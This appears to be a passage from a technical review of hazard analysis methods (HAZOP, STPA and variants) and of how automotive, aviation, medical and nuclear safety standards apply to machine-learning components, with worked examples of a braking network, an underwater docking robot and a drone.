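Standards in other industries have a similar place for hazard analysis. *Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis* (2015) describes it as a vital early step in both general and sector-specific standards. The five standards below cover most of the systems in which engineers now want to use learned components.

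| Standard | Field | Required analysis | Choice of method | What developers do with the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic and programmable safety systems in general | Hazard and risk analysis of the equipment and its controls | Open | Define safety functions and give each an integrity level |
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions in road vehicles | Hazard analysis and risk assessment | Open, with HAZOP and FMEA suggested | Set integrity levels, safety goals and safety requirements |
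| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies in road vehicles | Hazard identification, then a search for insufficiencies and what triggers them | Open, with STPA suggested in an annex | Set acceptance criteria, change the function, test it and monitor it in use |
| ARP4761A | Civil aircraft | Functional hazard assessment | Prescribed | Classify failures by severity, then set reliability targets and levels of development rigour |
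| ISO 14971 | Medical devices | Identification of foreseeable hazards, in normal use and after a fault | Open; HAZOP appears in the companion guidance | Estimate risks, control them and judge what remains |

Aviation is the exception. *Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis* says that under ARP4761, engineers start from a list of the aircraft's functions and consider failures and crew actions for each. They use a mixture of techniques, including fault trees, only in the later assessments. The first step is much like a HAZOP, since the analyst considers what happens if a function is lost or goes wrong. Guide words could help the analyst with this step, but a manufacturer could not simply submit a HAZOP in its place.

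The car safety standard, ISO 26262, began mentioning HAZOP fairly recently. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues, 2018) used the earlier edition, which suggested brainstorming, checklists, quality history, FMEA and field studies. The second edition suggests FMEA and HAZOP, according to *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues, 2020). Both papers cite Van Eikema Hommes's complaint that ISO 26262 gives too little guidance on how to identify hazards. This openness leaves room for HAZOP, but also for much weaker analyses.

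### From a hazard to a safety goal

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the third part of ISO 26262, sets out the early steps for a new vehicle system:

1. Define the system, its functions and its boundaries.
2. Combine its possible malfunctions with driving situations to find hazards at the level of the whole vehicle.
3. Rate each hazardous event by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises, and how easily people could control it. Together, the ratings give an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Events below A need only ordinary quality management.
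4. Write a safety goal for each event that has an ASIL, and derive safety requirements from the goal.

A HAZOP fits into the second step. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, carried out the whole sequence for the US road-safety agency, NHTSA. They used HAZOP and STPA to find vehicle-level hazards, assigned ASILs to them, and derived five safety goals. This is good evidence that a HAZOP fits the standard's process, but weaker evidence that the HAZOP was necessary, because the two methods contributed to one list of hazards. Becker and colleagues also credit STPA with all of their detailed requirements, 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones.

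Bagschik and colleagues had a harder case, an unmanned vehicle that follows road workers along the hard shoulder of a motorway to protect them from traffic. They judged that standard HAZOP needed changes because it had no guide words for driving. They drew a graph of the vehicle's skills and gave each type of skill its own guide words. Perception skills got "no", "nonexistent", "erroneous", "too large" and "too small". The guide words for planning skills included "physically not possible", which, when applied to the turn rate of a planned path, describes a path the vehicle cannot follow.

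They then used a database to combine these malfunctions with driving scenes. Graubohm and colleagues report that the project generated more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios, even though the vehicle does little more than follow another one. Experts would have had to assess each scenario, and many were duplicates.

Graubohm and colleagues traced the duplication to the pairing of every malfunction with every scene. If M is the set of malfunctions and S the set of scenes, the team has |M| × |S| combinations to examine. But many malfunctions look identical from outside the vehicle. The paper lists nine causes for a single drift into the oncoming lane, including poor lane detection, bad path planning and a defective wheel. Graubohm and colleagues therefore replace M with a smaller set D, which contains only visible deviations from the desired behaviour. The six main deviations combine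 three attributes (acceleration, braking and change of course) with two HAZOP guide words, one for an action that is absent when the situation requires it and one for an action that is improper.

This change suits learned components well. An observer who sees a car fail to brake cannot tell whether a sensor broke or an intact network missed a pedestrian, so the same table can cover both malfunctions and functional insufficiencies. But the table no longer shows the causes, so the team needs another analysis to identify them. The detailed perception guide words from Molloy and McDermid belong in that later analysis, not in the step where ISO 26262 suggests HAZOP.

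The amount of detail in a team's scenes also affects the integrity level. Bagschik and colleagues warn that a very detailed scene is less probable than a general one, so it gets a lower exposure rating and possibly a lower ASIL. They kept their scenes coarse partly for this reason. Otherwise, a team could weaken its own safety requirements by describing the hazard more precisely.

### Hazards without a fault

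ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so an object detector that works as built but misses a pedestrian falls largely outside it. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448; ISO, 2022) covers such cases. According to its introduction, ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". ISO 21448 does not make that assumption, and its scope explicitly includes functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms.

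*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that any severity or controllability rating above zero leaves a residual risk under ISO 21448. Some hazards with low ratings therefore appear in the ISO 21448 analysis but not in the ISO 26262 analysis.

Developers first identify hazards at vehicle level. They then look for the functional insufficiencies behind those hazards and for triggering conditions, the features of a situation that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), they next decide whether the function can be safe enough as it stands. If it cannot, they improve a component, restrict where or how the function operates, or take another measure. Developers then test the vehicle in known and unknown scenarios and continue to monitor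 it after sale.

Researchers have filled these slots with various methods. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) covers work that uses fault trees, event trees and STPA. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*, by Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues, uses a keyword technique based on HAZOP to find the hazards, then STPA to find their causes.

Their example is an automated people mover in Braunschweig, Germany, whose intended manoeuvre is to keep to its lane and stop at a bus stop. Applying "provided incorrectly" to this manoeuvre gives a vehicle that leaves its lane, mounts the kerb and comes too close to the people waiting. STPA then gives a two-part cause: snow covers the kerb (the triggering condition), and the vehicle was not designed to cope with covered kerbs (the functional insufficiency).

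Ahlbrecht and colleagues also apply the keywords to the conditions that make a manoeuvre correct. "Not provided" applied to "valid bus stop" describes a vehicle that stops correctly but in the wrong place, where the car behind may run into it. This partly answers the objection that HAZOP can find only departures from a stated intent. A team that varies the assumptions behind the intent can find situations where following it is dangerous, provided somebody has written those assumptions down.

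### The standards for HAZOP itself

HAZOP also has its own standards. The 2016 edition of IEC 61882, the HAZOP guide that BSI publishes in Britain, includes a worked example of an automatic train protection system. Britain's Ministry of Defence devoted a whole standard, Defence Standard 00-58, to HAZOP studies of systems containing programmable electronics. The ministry published an interim version in 1996 and a second edition in 2000, and has since withdrawn the standard.

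These documents cover how to conduct a study. An assessor could use IEC 61882 to check whether a team had a suitable leader, a proper design description and a complete record. Passing these checks would not show that the system is safe, or even that the team found the right hazards. The 2016 edition also dropped the first edition's separate clause on auditing.

IEC 61882 excludes "checklist HAZOP" and "knowledge-based HAZOP" and describes the term HAZOP as inappropriate for such techniques. This could matter for some newer AI proposals. Working through "bias amplification" and "drift" as a list of known faults may be useful, but a developer could have trouble presenting it as a HAZOP under the standard. The standard also advises teams to confirm beforehand that HAZOP suits the task.

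### Who holds this view

Most researchers who hold this view apply it rather than argue for it. Bagschik and colleagues set out to follow ISO 26262 and used modified guide words for one step. Ahlbrecht and colleagues call hazard identification "the basis for a comprehensive safety argumentation", so the rest of the argument must come from other work. Molloy and McDermid likewise intend their perception analysis as an input to an assurance process.

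The most explicit version of the argument is about STPA, a rival to HAZOP. In *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*, Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017) note that STPA cannot rate risks, while the ISO 26262 hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) can. They conclude that "STPA and HARA are complementary to each other" and use the results of one as input to the other. The same reasoning applies to HAZOP and to almost any competent hazard method, so it shows that HAZOP is compatible with the standards but gives no reason to prefer it. Ahlbrecht and colleagues accept that other systematic top-down techniques might work equally well in their hazard-identification step.

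The automotive examples also offer little information about machine learning. Becker and colleagues analysed a generic lane-centring system, and Bagschik and colleagues described their vehicle by its functions, before the technical design was settled. Both studies show that guide words can identify hazards for an ISO 26262 analysis, but neither traces a hazard to a trained network and then provides evidence that the network is good enough.

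### After the hazard analysis

The main weakness of this argument is that fitting HAZOP into the hazard analysis step does not show that developers can complete the later steps for a learned component. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) divides a functional safety assessment into eight steps: hazard analysis, risk assessment, mitigation, safety requirements, design, verification and validation, maintenance, and certification.

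Suppose a HAZOP team finds the deviation "the software classes a pedestrian as a vehicle". The hazard is easy to describe and would probably get a high ASIL, but the corresponding requirement is hard to write. The National Academies report points out that nobody has a clear way to specify formally that an image contains a car, and a pedestrian is no easier to specify. In practice the training data serve as the specification, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input.

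Learning-enabled systems are also hard to verify. According to the National Academies, formal proof methods cover only narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on testing. The main argument for replacing the older standards is that their clauses on software verification assume a different kind of software.

OSHA's five-year review suits a plant whose layout stays the same. A perception system on public roads will keep encountering new kinds of objects, and the National Academies report concludes that developers must continually collect data and retrain the system. Each retraining could invalidate part of the earlier hazard analysis, so the team would have to review that analysis far more often than every five years.

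ISO 26262 also includes an independence assumption that learned components may not satisfy. Graubohm and colleagues explain that analysts considering a malfunction in one system must presume that every other sufficiently independent system works correctly. As Chambers warned, components trained on similar data may fail together.

The process-industry precedent depends on a separation between hazard and safeguard that many learning-enabled systems lack. In the reactor, the chemistry creates the danger but does not need to be certified. The integrity level applies to a trip that engineers can specify in a sentence and test on a schedule. In a self-driving car, the learned perception system can cause the hazard and may also be the only part of the car that could detect it.

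Designers can restore some of the separation. A conventional emergency brake with its own radar could serve as the trip, as could a rule that keeps an underwater robot far from obstacles when its classifier is uncertain. The HAZOP would then place a requirement on a component that the existing standards can handle. The robot's rule is less secure than the radar because it relies on the classifier's estimate of its own uncertainty. The National Academies report similarly warns that detectors that check whether a vehicle is still within its permitted operating conditions will also make errors if they are learned components.

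## The case for replacing standards that do not fit learned software

A developer who uses a HAZOP for hazard analysis still has to satisfy a standard's clauses on software verification, several of which assume hand-written code. Some researchers argue that standards should drop or rewrite those clauses for learned components. Developers would instead start from each system's hazards and argue, with evidence, that they have controlled them.

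The clauses on structural coverage, design review and tracing requirements to code fit learned software worst. They appear in both DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, and Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software in cars. DO-178C has five software levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Developers must meet more objectives at higher levels.

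### Tracing requirements to code

DO-178C requires developers to link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and to link the code back to the requirements. Developers use these links to confirm that they have implemented every requirement and to find code that serves no requirement and may therefore do something nobody intended.

A neural network's code is a short program that multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results. The network's behaviour depends mostly on the weights, which a training algorithm sets. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, conclude that engineers cannot in practice trace individual weights to the functions they implement. Engineers can still trace a requirement such as "recognise runway signs" to the network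 as a whole, but that link covers every weight at once, so it is little help in finding unintended behaviour.

DO-178C has separate provisions for data files that change what a program does, such as configuration tables. Dmitriev and colleagues reject applying these provisions to a network's weights because the developer would have to verify all the behaviour the file produces, which is practical for a small table but not for a large network.

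Developers can keep a different kind of trace, which records the data and the training run behind each version of a model. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report that the European aviation regulator, EASA, expects such records. These records help engineers find the cause of an error, but do not show which part of the network meets which requirement.

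### Structural coverage

Structural coverage is the share of a program's structure that its tests have run. Statement coverage counts the statements run, and branch coverage counts the paths taken out of each decision. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. DO-178C requires statement coverage at Level C and adds the stricter measures at Levels B and A.

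A very small network shows why these measures reveal so little about learned software. Suppose it decides whether a car should brake for an obstacle. Its inputs are the distance to the obstacle, d, in metres, and the closing speed, v, in metres per second. The car should brake whenever it would reach the obstacle within two seconds, which means whenever d is less than 2v. After training, the network performs this calculation (invented for illustration):

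- h1 = max(0, 2v − d)
- h2 = max(0, v − 25)
- score = h1 − 6 × h2

A separate component applies the brakes if the score is positive.

A tester tries d = 20 and v = 15. Then h1 is 10, h2 is 0 and the score is 10, so the car correctly brakes. This single test runs every line, and it runs both branches inside the "max" function because 2v − d is positive and v − 25 is negative. Coverage is therefore 100% on all three measures. But at d = 20 and v = 35, when the car is about 0.6 seconds from the obstacle, h1 is 50, h2 is 10 and the score is −10, so the car does not brake.

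A programmer could make the same mistake by writing a separate rule for speeds above 25 metres per second. The test at 15 would not run that rule, so the coverage tool would flag it and the tester would add a test at high speed. In the network, the faulty rule consists of a few numbers in lines of code that run every time, so the tool does not flag it.

The same thing happens in large networks. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage. A developer can therefore satisfy the clause with little effort and learn almost nothing from doing so. In one respect this is worse than a clause nobody can satisfy, because the compliance record looks complete.

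Researchers have proposed measures designed for networks, such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the tests activate. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, suggest that such measures could achieve the purpose of the ISO 26262 coverage clause. In the braking example, neuron coverage would help at first, because the test at 15 leaves h2 at zero, which prompts a test at a higher speed. But if that test uses d = 20 and v = 26, the score is 26 and the car correctly brakes, so the two tests activate both units without finding the fault.

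### Reviewing a readable design

An engineer who read the braking network would probably question the 6, because it makes the car less likely to brake at higher speeds. Standards rely on this kind of reading. ISO 26262 lists walk-throughs and inspections among its verification methods, and DO-178C has objectives for checking that detailed requirements are accurate and consistent.

Nobody can read a network with millions of weights in this way. *Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning* (Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues, 2021), a review of US nuclear requirements for the Idaho National Laboratory, says that verification by design review "is not always feasible" for such models. It adds that testing from the outside may not reveal a hidden bias. For example, a fire detector trained on images that often include firefighters might report a firefighter as a fire.

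Salay and Czarnecki point out that a readable model would be useful even without a specification. Everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians, so a reviewer who could follow a pedestrian detector's reasoning could spot bad logic in it.

### How much of the existing standards still applies

The aviation industry assessed its own system, hardware and software standards in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a joint project of SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE, published as AIR6988 and *ER-022* respectively. The notice for *ER-022* describes it as a gap analysis to establish how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used". Warwick, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, reports that it found the existing standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and concluded that the industry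 will have to develop new means of compliance.

Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise concerns that go beyond code, including specifications that consist of data, gaps in the training data, unintended behaviour, and the difficulty of combining a probabilistic component with conventional ones. They conclude that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own, a milder position than the one in EUROCAE's notice. On that reading, developers would keep the old methods and add to them.

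Dmitriev and colleagues found that a developer can meet every DO-178C objective that applies at Level D, the lowest level for software that can affect safety. They treat training as finished before software development begins. The trained network then counts as the low-level requirements, the detailed description from which programmers write the code. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so nobody has to trace or review the network. The developer writes the higher-level requirements in ordinary text and tests the software against them.

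This is a legitimate route for minor functions, but it works because Level D leaves out the objectives that learned software has trouble meeting. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) covers Level C, where those objectives apply. It reports that there is no relevant way to measure how well tests cover the network's low-level requirements, and it omits statement coverage because the result would not be representative. It also notes that EASA's guidance on machine learning has no corresponding objectives for some of these items. The newer guidance therefore does not yet replace all the old objectives that do not work.

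For cars, Salay and Czarnecki assessed every software requirement in the first edition of ISO 26262 Part 6. They identified two obstacles, the lack of a complete specification and the difficulty of interpreting a trained model. To measure the effect, they gave each method a weight of 2 if the standard highly recommends it and 1 if the standard recommends it, then calculated

usable share = total weight of usable methods ÷ total weight of all methods.

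These are the averages over the four integrity levels:

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that detects pedestrians has both problems. Salay and Czarnecki did not score this combination, but a method that fails for either problem alone also fails for both together, so the shares of usable methods can be no higher than 26% and 52%.

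The detailed assessment is less bleak, because many requirements survive with changes:

| Requirement in ISO 26262 Part 6 | Does it apply to a learned component? | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|
| Coding guidelines | Mostly not | Keep practices that make a model easier to interpret |
| Software safety requirements | Partly | Specify as much behaviour as possible, and add requirements for the data |
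| Checking those requirements | Yes | Also check that they cover the range of inputs |
| Fault tolerance | Yes | Adapt the strategies to learned components |
| Code design principles | No | Develop equivalents, which do not yet exist |
| Unit testing | Mostly | Adapt some methods |
| Structural coverage | Not directly | Use measures designed for the type of model |
| Realistic test environment | Yes, and it matters more | None |
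| Verification of the unit's design | Mostly, if people can interpret the model | Solve the interpretation problem |

Some of the surviving requirements are very demanding. Salay and Czarnecki interpret them to mean that every failure on the test set is serious and needs careful assessment, at all integrity levels. If a detector is right on 99% of 10,000 test images, the developer would have to assess 100 failures. A programmer can normally fix a bug after finding an input that triggers it, but retraining a network to correct its answer on one image may change its answers on others.

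The Idaho review covers the use of computer vision in nuclear plants to read analogue gauges and watch for fires. It identifies problems that the car and aircraft assessments mention less. Two training runs by the same person on the same machine can produce different results, which makes verification harder to repeat. Plants use diverse systems to guard against shared faults, but overlap among public datasets can undermine this protection. If the test data overlap with the training data, the test results will look too good.

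Al Rashdan and colleagues mostly suggest extra measures, such as keeping a controlled copy of the data and comparing models with different designs. They do not propose abandoning the nuclear requirements, and they still expect the developer to identify hazards, carry out an FMEA and make the system fail safely. They treat verification as separate work.

### Arguing from goals instead of prescribed activities

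The proposed alternative is goal-based assurance, in which a clause states what the developer must show, such as the absence of dangerous unintended behaviour, and lets the developer choose the evidence. A prescriptive clause instead requires a specific activity, such as measuring statement coverage.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, found that about 40% of the standard's 34 techniques for individual software units do not apply to ML components at all. One is a rule against using the same variable name for several purposes, which has no equivalent in a trained model. They suggest that the standard instead specify techniques by their intent and maturity. The naming rule is meant to make mistakes easier to see, so the standard could require any accepted technique that improves clarity.

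A full goal-based argument would start from the hazards. For the braking network it might go like this:

1. A HAZOP team applies "no" to the braking command and finds that the car could hit an obstacle.
2. The developer writes a safety requirement that the score must be positive whenever d is less than 2v, up to the car's maximum closing speed.
3. The developer chooses evidence to suit the component. For a network this small, a solver could check the requirement for every permitted input, and it would find the failure at v = 35 that full structural coverage missed.
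4. After correcting the network, the developer argues in an assurance case that the network, sensors and brakes together control the hazard. An assessor judges the argument.

Supporters of this approach want developers to focus on gathering evidence about the hazard instead of on activities that reveal nothing about it. The example favours their case because its requirement can be written as a single inequality, and no such formula exists for recognising a pedestrian.

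Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose partial specifications, which are rules that every correct answer must satisfy even though they do not determine the answer. For example, anything taller than eight feet is almost certainly not a pedestrian. Another kind of rule is an invariant, a change to the input that should leave the output the same. If F is the classifier, I is an image and g moves its contents one pixel to the right, then

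F(g(I)) = F(I)

should hold for every image. Developers can use such rules to train the model, to test it and to check its outputs in operation.

These rules run into what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. A developer might define a pedestrian as something with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, but must then define a head and an arm in terms of pixels. They also propose first checking whether the developer can fully specify a function, in which case conventional code should implement it. Detecting any obstacle within ten metres would probably pass this check, but detecting pedestrians would not. The check would leave less software for which the old clauses need replacing.

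The nearest position to replacing a standard with HAZOP comes from Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They say that industry and academia are moving towards a consensus on using assurance cases for learning-enabled systems, and they set out a chain of methods for building one:

1. An extended HAZOP identifies the hazards.
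2. A fault tree with probabilities divides the safety target for the whole system among its functions, including those of the ML component.
3. A comparison with human performance or with systems that do not use AI helps to justify the target.
4. A statistical model estimates the component's probability of misclassification per input.
5. An assurance case connects this evidence to the claim that the whole system is safe.

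HAZOP is essential at the start of this chain, but the evidence that the component is good enough comes from the statistical model. None of the researchers discussed here proposes replacing a standard with HAZOP alone.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has already approved a method of compliance for a small network that Collins Aerospace built to suggest efficient cruising altitudes to pilots, who remain free to ignore it. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company first submitted a description of the network and its intended operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The function was at Level D, and the FAA did not relax the usual assurance requirements for the network, so the approval is weak evidence for using this approach on more dangerous functions.

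Goal-based arguments also depend heavily on the people who write and judge them. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) discusses a method by Schnitzer and colleagues that turns known AI safety concerns into requirements a developer can check. Its trial on a driverless regional train covered inaccurate labels, unrealistic synthetic data and lack of robustness. The review concludes that several concerns have no universal measure and that some requirements rely on subjective expert judgement. The review proposes adding AI-specific activities, such as dataset validation and monitoring for drift, to established certification processes.

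### Why more hazard analysis does not fill the gap

Hazard analysis identifies what can go wrong, but verification is needed to show whether the developer has prevented it. In the braking example, the HAZOP team could correctly identify "no braking" as dangerous without knowing whether the network ever fails to brake. A more detailed analysis might add the deviation "no braking at high speed", but somebody would still have to check whether the network brakes at high speed.

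Salay and colleagues found that the advice on failure analysis in ISO 26262 still works for learned components, because they fail as other software does, by giving an incorrect output. That explanation is a little too simple, since an accurate output can also be dangerous. The clauses that do not work for learned components are mainly about verification. Salay and Czarnecki call verification and testing the "heart and soul" of safety assurance. Extra hazard analysis would therefore strengthen a part of the standard that still works without fixing the verification clauses.

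HAZOP can help with some of the evidence that would take the place of the three clauses more than with the rest:

| Clause | What it normally establishes | Possible evidence for a network | What a HAZOP can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | The software meets each requirement and does nothing extra | Data requirements linked to hazards, with records of each training run | The hazards to which the data requirements refer |
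| Structural coverage | The tests reach the whole program | Tests across the range of operating conditions, including small disturbances to the input | Errors and conditions for the tests to include |
| Design review | Experts have checked the logic | A model that is easier to interpret, or explanations of its outputs | Very little |

Supporters of replacement can reasonably answer that the old clauses never measured safety directly either. Salay and Czarnecki explain that ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that sufficiently rigorous development will reduce errors to an acceptable level, and that it does not focus on measuring the error rate. Good measurements of a trained network could be more informative than a complete set of trace links. The FAA is similarly concerned that the new aviation standard for machine learning emphasises the development process over the deployed system. This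 is a strong argument for asking for different evidence, but a HAZOP does not provide measurements of the trained network.

Hazard analysis can also help committees decide what the replacement clauses should require. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021) describes how the group behind the aviation gap analysis planned to do this. The group would list the errors that could enter at each stage of ML development, work out the worst credible effect of each on the model, and write an assurance objective for every error that could affect safety. The lifecycle worksheets in HILLS would suit the first two steps well. But the developer would still have to provide evidence for each objective, and the paper shows the new standard operating alongside DO-178C.

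## The case that guide words are the wrong tool

Critics of guide words argue that a learned component can cause an accident without deviating from anything a designer specified, so a team that searches for deviations may find nothing. This objection doesn't depend on any safety standard. Many of these critics prefer STPA, in which analysts examine each command in a system and identify when it would be dangerous.

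### Where a search for deviations falls short

In the HILLS paper, Qi and colleagues state HAZOP's underlying assumption that a problem can arise only when something deviates from the intended design. Leveson and Thomas (2018) reject this assumption in the *STPA Handbook* and tell analysts not to presume that the specified functions are safe, that the requirements are correct or that operators will behave as expected. One hazard they want analysts to include is controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground.

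A learned component may have no stated intent to deviate from. In reinforcement learning, the nearest equivalent is the reward function, which, as *RL-STPA* points out, implicitly defines every objective, including safety. Suppose developers reward an underwater robot for docking quickly but forget to penalise it for scraping the dock. A robot that scrapes the dock on its way in can still earn a high reward, so by that measure it has not deviated. A team could catch the mistake by treating the reward function as a node and applying the guide word "incomplete", but it would have to work out the full intent for itself to see what was missing.

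Accidents can also happen when every part works as its designer intended. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the device disabled them, and they blocked the decks until tow trucks arrived. Applying guide words to the device would probably not have helped, because the device worked as intended and finding the hazard required someone to think of a car on a ferry.

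Leveson and Thomas make the same point with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors on the legs. The sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded, which the software requirements did not mention, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. This example is weaker evidence against guide words than the ferry. SHARD's guide word "commission" covers information that arrives when none should, and the touchdown signal is an obvious place to apply it. A team could have found the danger of a false signal without knowing that the legs would cause one.

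A third difficulty is that one cause can affect many nodes. Murky water might degrade the robot's camera images, object detection and position estimate, and a HAZOP would record these in separate rows. Qi and colleagues note that "erratic trajectory" appears at several nodes, and suggest that it may therefore occur more often and deserve priority. The repeated entries could equally come from a single cause that the team has counted several times.

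Fault trees can solve part of this problem. Dong and colleagues make each hazard from their HAZOP, such as "loss of a safe distance to assets", the top event of a fault tree, and each chain of causes becomes a path in the tree. If murky water appears on two paths, the analyst can enter it as one shared event, but somebody has to notice that the two entries are the same. Molloy and McDermid add that failures in deployed perception systems interact in complex ways, and that their combined effect can depend on the order they occur in.

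### How quickly the grid grows

The HILLS example has 11 nodes and a list of eight guide words for its lower levels. If each node has three attributes (an assumption for illustration) and the team uses all eight words throughout, the number of deviations is

11 × 3 × 8 = 264

for one operating mode. At five minutes each, the review takes 22 hours. If the robot has four modes, such as searching, approaching, docking and surfacing, there are 1,056 deviations and the review takes 88 hours.

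The same deviation can have different effects in different modes. Molloy and McDermid's example is a cruise control that underestimates the relative speed of the car in front. The effect differs between pulling away from a standstill and holding a steady speed, so they accept that their tables need an extra column for the mode.

Many of the 264 cells will make no sense or repeat an earlier finding, so a team could get through them. Combinations of deviations are a much bigger problem. Even in one mode, there are

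264 × 263 ÷ 2 = 34,716

possible pairs, or about 2,900 hours of discussion at the same rate. No team will do this by hand. The ordinary grid therefore takes a long time and still leaves out most interactions.

### STPA's four steps on the docking task

Leveson and Thomas treat safety as a control problem, in which an accident happens because the system failed to keep itself within safe limits, whether or not a part broke. Their method has four steps. The illustration below applies them to an underwater robot and is based on the workflow in the HILLS paper.

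1. Define the losses and hazards. The losses here are damage to the robot and damage to the dock. A hazard must be a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions, and that the system never needs to be in. "Near the dock" fails this test, because the robot has to approach the dock to park. "Too close to the dock for its speed and heading" passes.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what sends commands, and what feedback comes back. The operator can start or abort the mission. The path planner tells the thrusters to advance, hold position or back away. Its feedback comes from the camera, through the object detector YOLO.
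3. Identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. The analyst considers four types for each command.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not take effect.

Take the command "back away". One safeguard in the HILLS worksheets is that the robot keeps the maximum safe distance when it is uncertain, and the planner could use this command to do so. The third step might give these results:

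| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The planner does not order the robot to back away when it is approaching the dock out of line |
| Provided | The planner orders the robot to back away when it is already partly inside the dock |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The planner gives the order when the robot no longer has room to stop |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The planner cancels the order before the robot has moved clear of the dock |

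A node-by-node review could easily miss the second row because every part works as designed. As the robot enters, the dock fills the camera's view and its outline disappears, so YOLO's confidence is appropriately low. The planner applies its distance rule, and the thrusters back the robot away. This safeguard causes a collision when a cross-current swings the robot's stern into the dock. A suitable requirement would be that once any part of the robot is inside the dock, the planner must rely on acoustic guidance instead of the distance rule.

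In a HAZOP worksheet, the distance rule is listed in the mitigation column, where the team has little reason to question it. In STPA, the rule produces a command, which the analyst examines like any other. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to record an unsafe control action even if another safeguard is expected to prevent the harm.

A good HAZOP team could still find this hazard. The 11 nodes in the HILLS example do not include the path planner, but if the team added it and applied "reverse" to the robot's movement, they would identify the case where the robot backs out when it should go in. STPA's four types of unsafe control action are much like guide words. The bigger difference is that STPA requires the analyst to state the context that makes each command unsafe.

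Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete. This means only that every unsafe command fits one of them. An analyst can still miss a dangerous context, such as a robot being halfway into a dock.

### STPA also struggles with learned components

Standard STPA assumes that analysts can identify individual commands and reason about why a controller gives them. A policy trained by reinforcement learning turns observations directly into actions, and its reasoning is spread across a neural network. According to *RL-STPA*, a naive analysis would have to cover every combination of state and action at once, which is impractical. The combinatorial objection therefore also applies to STPA.

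*RL-STPA* divides the mission into phases instead. In its case study, a simulated delivery drone must fly through a forest without coming within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. The paper identifies four unsafe control actions in obstacle avoidance, such as turning too late or too weakly, and then tests the trained drone in wind.

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Flights that avoided the obstacle |
|---|---|
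| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The drone also came too close to the tree in still air, without hitting it. These findings are useful, but they came from the flight tests, and an ordinary robustness test with wind would have produced the same figures. The STPA categories helped the researchers describe the failures, mostly as steering of the wrong strength, but did not explain why the network steered that way. *RL-STPA* concludes that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, which is hard to accept when one flight in 20 failed at that speed.

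STPA, like an ordinary HAZOP, tends to leave out the training process. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong et al., 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to such systems. Only two modelled the system's development as well as its operation, and none analysed the inside of the learned component.

Several of these researchers had also worked on HILLS. Their remedy, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for the stages of ML development and the layers of the network. They demonstrated it on a car's emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning. One of the unsafe control actions they found was a developer's "incomplete reward function design", which ordinary STPA would miss if its diagram began at deployment.

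DeepSTPA describes such errors by dividing STPA's "provided" type into "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed", which are four of the five new guide words from HILLS. DeepSTPA changes the diagram but still needs guide words, which weakens the claim that they are the wrong tool.

### The argument for STPA in frontier AI

The most ambitious case for STPA concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) observed that developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but did not describe a systematic way to identify hazards. Mylius argues that without one, a company cannot be very confident that it has found all the significant risks.

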